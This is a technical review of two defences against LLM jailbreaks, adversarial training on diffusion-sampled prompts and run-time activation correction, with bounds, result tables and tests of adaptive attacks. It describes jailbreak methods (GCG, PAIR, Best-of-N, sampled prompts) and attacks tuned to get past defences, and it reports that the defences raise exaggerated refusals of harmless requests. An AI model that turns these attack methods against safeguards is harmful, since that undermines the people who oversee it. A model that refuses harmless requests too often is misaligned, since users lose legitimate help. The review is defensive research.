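Most language models predict a response from a prompt and cannot easily do the reverse. A diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so it can fill in a prompt when given the response. Hu and colleagues used such a model, LLaDA-8B, to sample 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. They kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour and ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

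Write s(x | y) for the distribution of sampled prompts. Distributional adversarial training, as they call the method, minimizes

E[ max over δ of { log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(r | x + δ) } ] + λ · E[ KL( p_old(· | x), p_θ(· | x) ) ].

The first average is over harmful responses y and prompts x drawn from s(x | y). The second is over ordinary prompts and penalizes changes from the model's behaviour before this training. λ sets the weight of that penalty.

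### What the bound guarantees

Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss when prompts come from q(x | y), and R_diff the same average when they come from s(x | y). If the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M, Hu and colleagues prove that

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε, provided that E_y[ TV( q(· | y), s(· | y) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here ε is a limit on the diffusion model's error, not an attack radius. For a given response, turning one prompt distribution into the other requires moving probability mass equal to their total variation distance. Each unit of mass moved can change the average loss by at most 2M. Averaging over the harmful responses proves the bound.

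Nobody has measured ε, and it could easily be large for long prompts. If the diffusion model gives 2% of its probability at each of 50 positions to tokens that never occur there in real prompts, the total variation distance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. The bound is then 1.28M, compared with the limit of 2M that holds for any two averages between −M and M.

Filtering weakens the guarantee much further. Even if the diffusion model matched q perfectly, keeping only the most effective 1.6% of its prompts would give a distribution about 0.98 from q in total variation distance. The selected prompts make better training data, but the theorem does not explain why. The 1,600 prompts are also a finite sample, and the theorem does not account for sampling error.

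The loss −log p_θ(r | x + δ) grows without bound as the refusal becomes less likely. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would give a finite upper bound M. In training, however, they removed the loss thresholds used in earlier continuous methods because the models became more robust without them.

The bound also concerns an average over prompts, and a low average does not stop an attacker who keeps trying until one prompt works.

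### A radius of infinity

Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius to infinity (10 million in their settings) and limit only the number of attack steps, to 20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but the method no longer has an explicit perturbation ball.

If the radius were truly infinite, an attacker could change the embeddings of any prompt into those of any other sequence with the same number of tokens. All prompts of the same length would then have the same worst-case loss for a given response, and new prompts could improve coverage only by adding new lengths. The starting prompts matter because the attack stops after a few steps. How far it gets depends on the step size and the model's gradients, which change during training, so the set of distributions covered has no fixed description.

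### Results on two models

The main tests used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench and five types of attack: GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, repeated direct requests and prompts sampled by a diffusion model. A behaviour counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. XSTest measures helpfulness by checking for exaggerated refusals, and higher scores are better.

| Model and training | Broken by sampled prompts | Broken by any attack | XSTest |
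|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Llama3-8B, continuous | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Llama3-8B, distributional | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 100% | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, continuous | 92% | 93% | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 75% | 75% | 0.388 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distributional | 14% | 18% | 0.464 |

MixAT, the next best method, trains on both real adversarial text and perturbed embeddings. *MixAT* says it uses both because continuous perturbations do not always capture the weaknesses that text attacks exploit.

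On both models, the distributional method more than halves the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack. It also makes both models less helpful. On Llama3-8B, continuous training alone gives the same XSTest score, so adding sampled prompts does not visibly reduce helpfulness further. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding them does lower the score, although MixAT scores lower still.

Nearly all of the advantage over MixAT comes from one attack, which samples prompts in the same way as the training method. Without that attack, the share of Llama3-8B behaviours broken by at least one of the other four would be between 4% and 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for the distributional method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges would be 5% to 7% and 5% to 8%, respectively. The training and test behaviours come from different collections, so the model did not simply memorize the test. But the comparison does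 not include translated or reworded requests from another source, even though failures on such requests motivated the method.

Some evidence suggests that the sampled prompts expose a general weakness. Prompts found using Llama3-8B worked on five other models more often than prompts from GCG or Best-of-N did. They were also more varied, though a varied sample can still miss whole groups of prompts.

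### Which parts of the method matter

Training Llama3-8B on the sampled prompts without perturbing their embeddings reduced the success rate of sampled prompts to 23%, lower than the full method's 32%. But Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of behaviours against this model, and on none against the model trained with the full method. Better coverage did not replace the search for bad perturbations, which supports the distinction between the two sources of error.

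Training on more sampled prompts per behaviour also helped. Sampled prompts broke 54% of test behaviours when training used one prompt per behaviour, and 22% when it used 16. These models had XSTest scores of around 0.4, so the 22% is not directly comparable with the 32% in the main test.

The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour, it withstood sampled prompts for 39% of test behaviours. Training on the 16 most effective raised this to 78%, and training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. They interpret this as evidence that training has to cover the harmful part of the prompt distribution. The same result would also be expected if a model learns little from prompts that do not cause a failure, whatever distribution they come from.

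Hu and colleagues also varied the penalty on changed behaviour and the number of attack steps. Their method was about as robust to sampled prompts as earlier adversarial training when its XSTest scores stayed close to the original model's. The earlier training had reduced helpfulness more.

### Simulated activations

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt, instead of sampling prompts. Their defence corrects these activations while the model runs and leaves its parameters unchanged.

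Training starts from activations h that occur when the model refuses a plain harmful request. It simulates those of a successful jailbreak by adding a vector of fixed length:

h′ = h + R·v, with ‖v‖ = 1.

An inner step searches for varied directions v that change the model's behaviour consistently and are hard for the current defence to correct. An outer step then improves the defence on the simulated activations. Unlike the embedding attack of Hu and colleagues, this attack has an explicit radius R, so the simulated distributions lie in a W∞ ball around the refusal activations. They fill only a small part of the ball because the attack uses a limited number of directions and shares them across prompts.

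The defence learns a function f that is higher for refusals than for other activations, and moves an activation uphill by repeating

h ← h + η·∇f(h).

Another term in training keeps the slope of f close to zero for harmless requests, so that the correction leaves them almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues obtain f from the dual formula for the W₁ distance,

W₁(μ, ν) = sup over f of { E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] },

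where f may rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. Here W₁ measures how far refusals are from other activations. It does not limit an attacker.

The tests used six attack types and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0% to 100%. With the defence, the average score fell from 14.9% to 4.0% for Llama-3-8B, from 59.7% to 5.3% for Mistral-7B and from 33.3% to 4.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of borderline but harmless questions rose from 2–7% to 17–23%. Every other defence in the comparison led to more of these refusals, but this one's training data included 500 examples from the benchmark that supplied the questions.

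To measure coverage, Chen and colleagues found the ten main directions of variation in the activations of each real attack. They then calculated how much of the 20 best-aligned simulated activations lay in those directions. Coverage rose during training as harmfulness fell, and both changed much less without the adversarial part of the inner step. The measure can overstate coverage, since 20 copies of one well-aligned activation would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues do not present these results as proof of a causal link.

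The average of 4.0% is not comparable with the 36% that Hu and colleagues report for their method. Both papers also tested two older defences, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, on Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues measured average harmfulness scores of 3.9% and 5.1% for them, but in the tests by Hu and colleagues, at least one attack broke 94% of behaviours for each defence. A low average over known attacks is therefore weak evidence that other prompts will fail.

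### Attacks designed for the defence

An attacker who knows the defence can attack it more effectively. When Chen and colleagues adapted a GCG attack to their correction, the harmfulness score on Mistral-7B rose from 7.1% under the ordinary attack to 15.5%, still far below the undefended model's 63.3%.

For other published defences the difference was much larger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The study adapted gradient-based, reinforcement-learning and search attacks to each defence, and also used human testers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in these tests the rates exceeded 90% for most of them.

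That evaluation came out before the methods of Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, so it tested neither. The 36% and 18% for distributional training are one-sided bounds, like AutoAttack scores for image classifiers. An attacker with the same access could break at least those shares of the behaviours.
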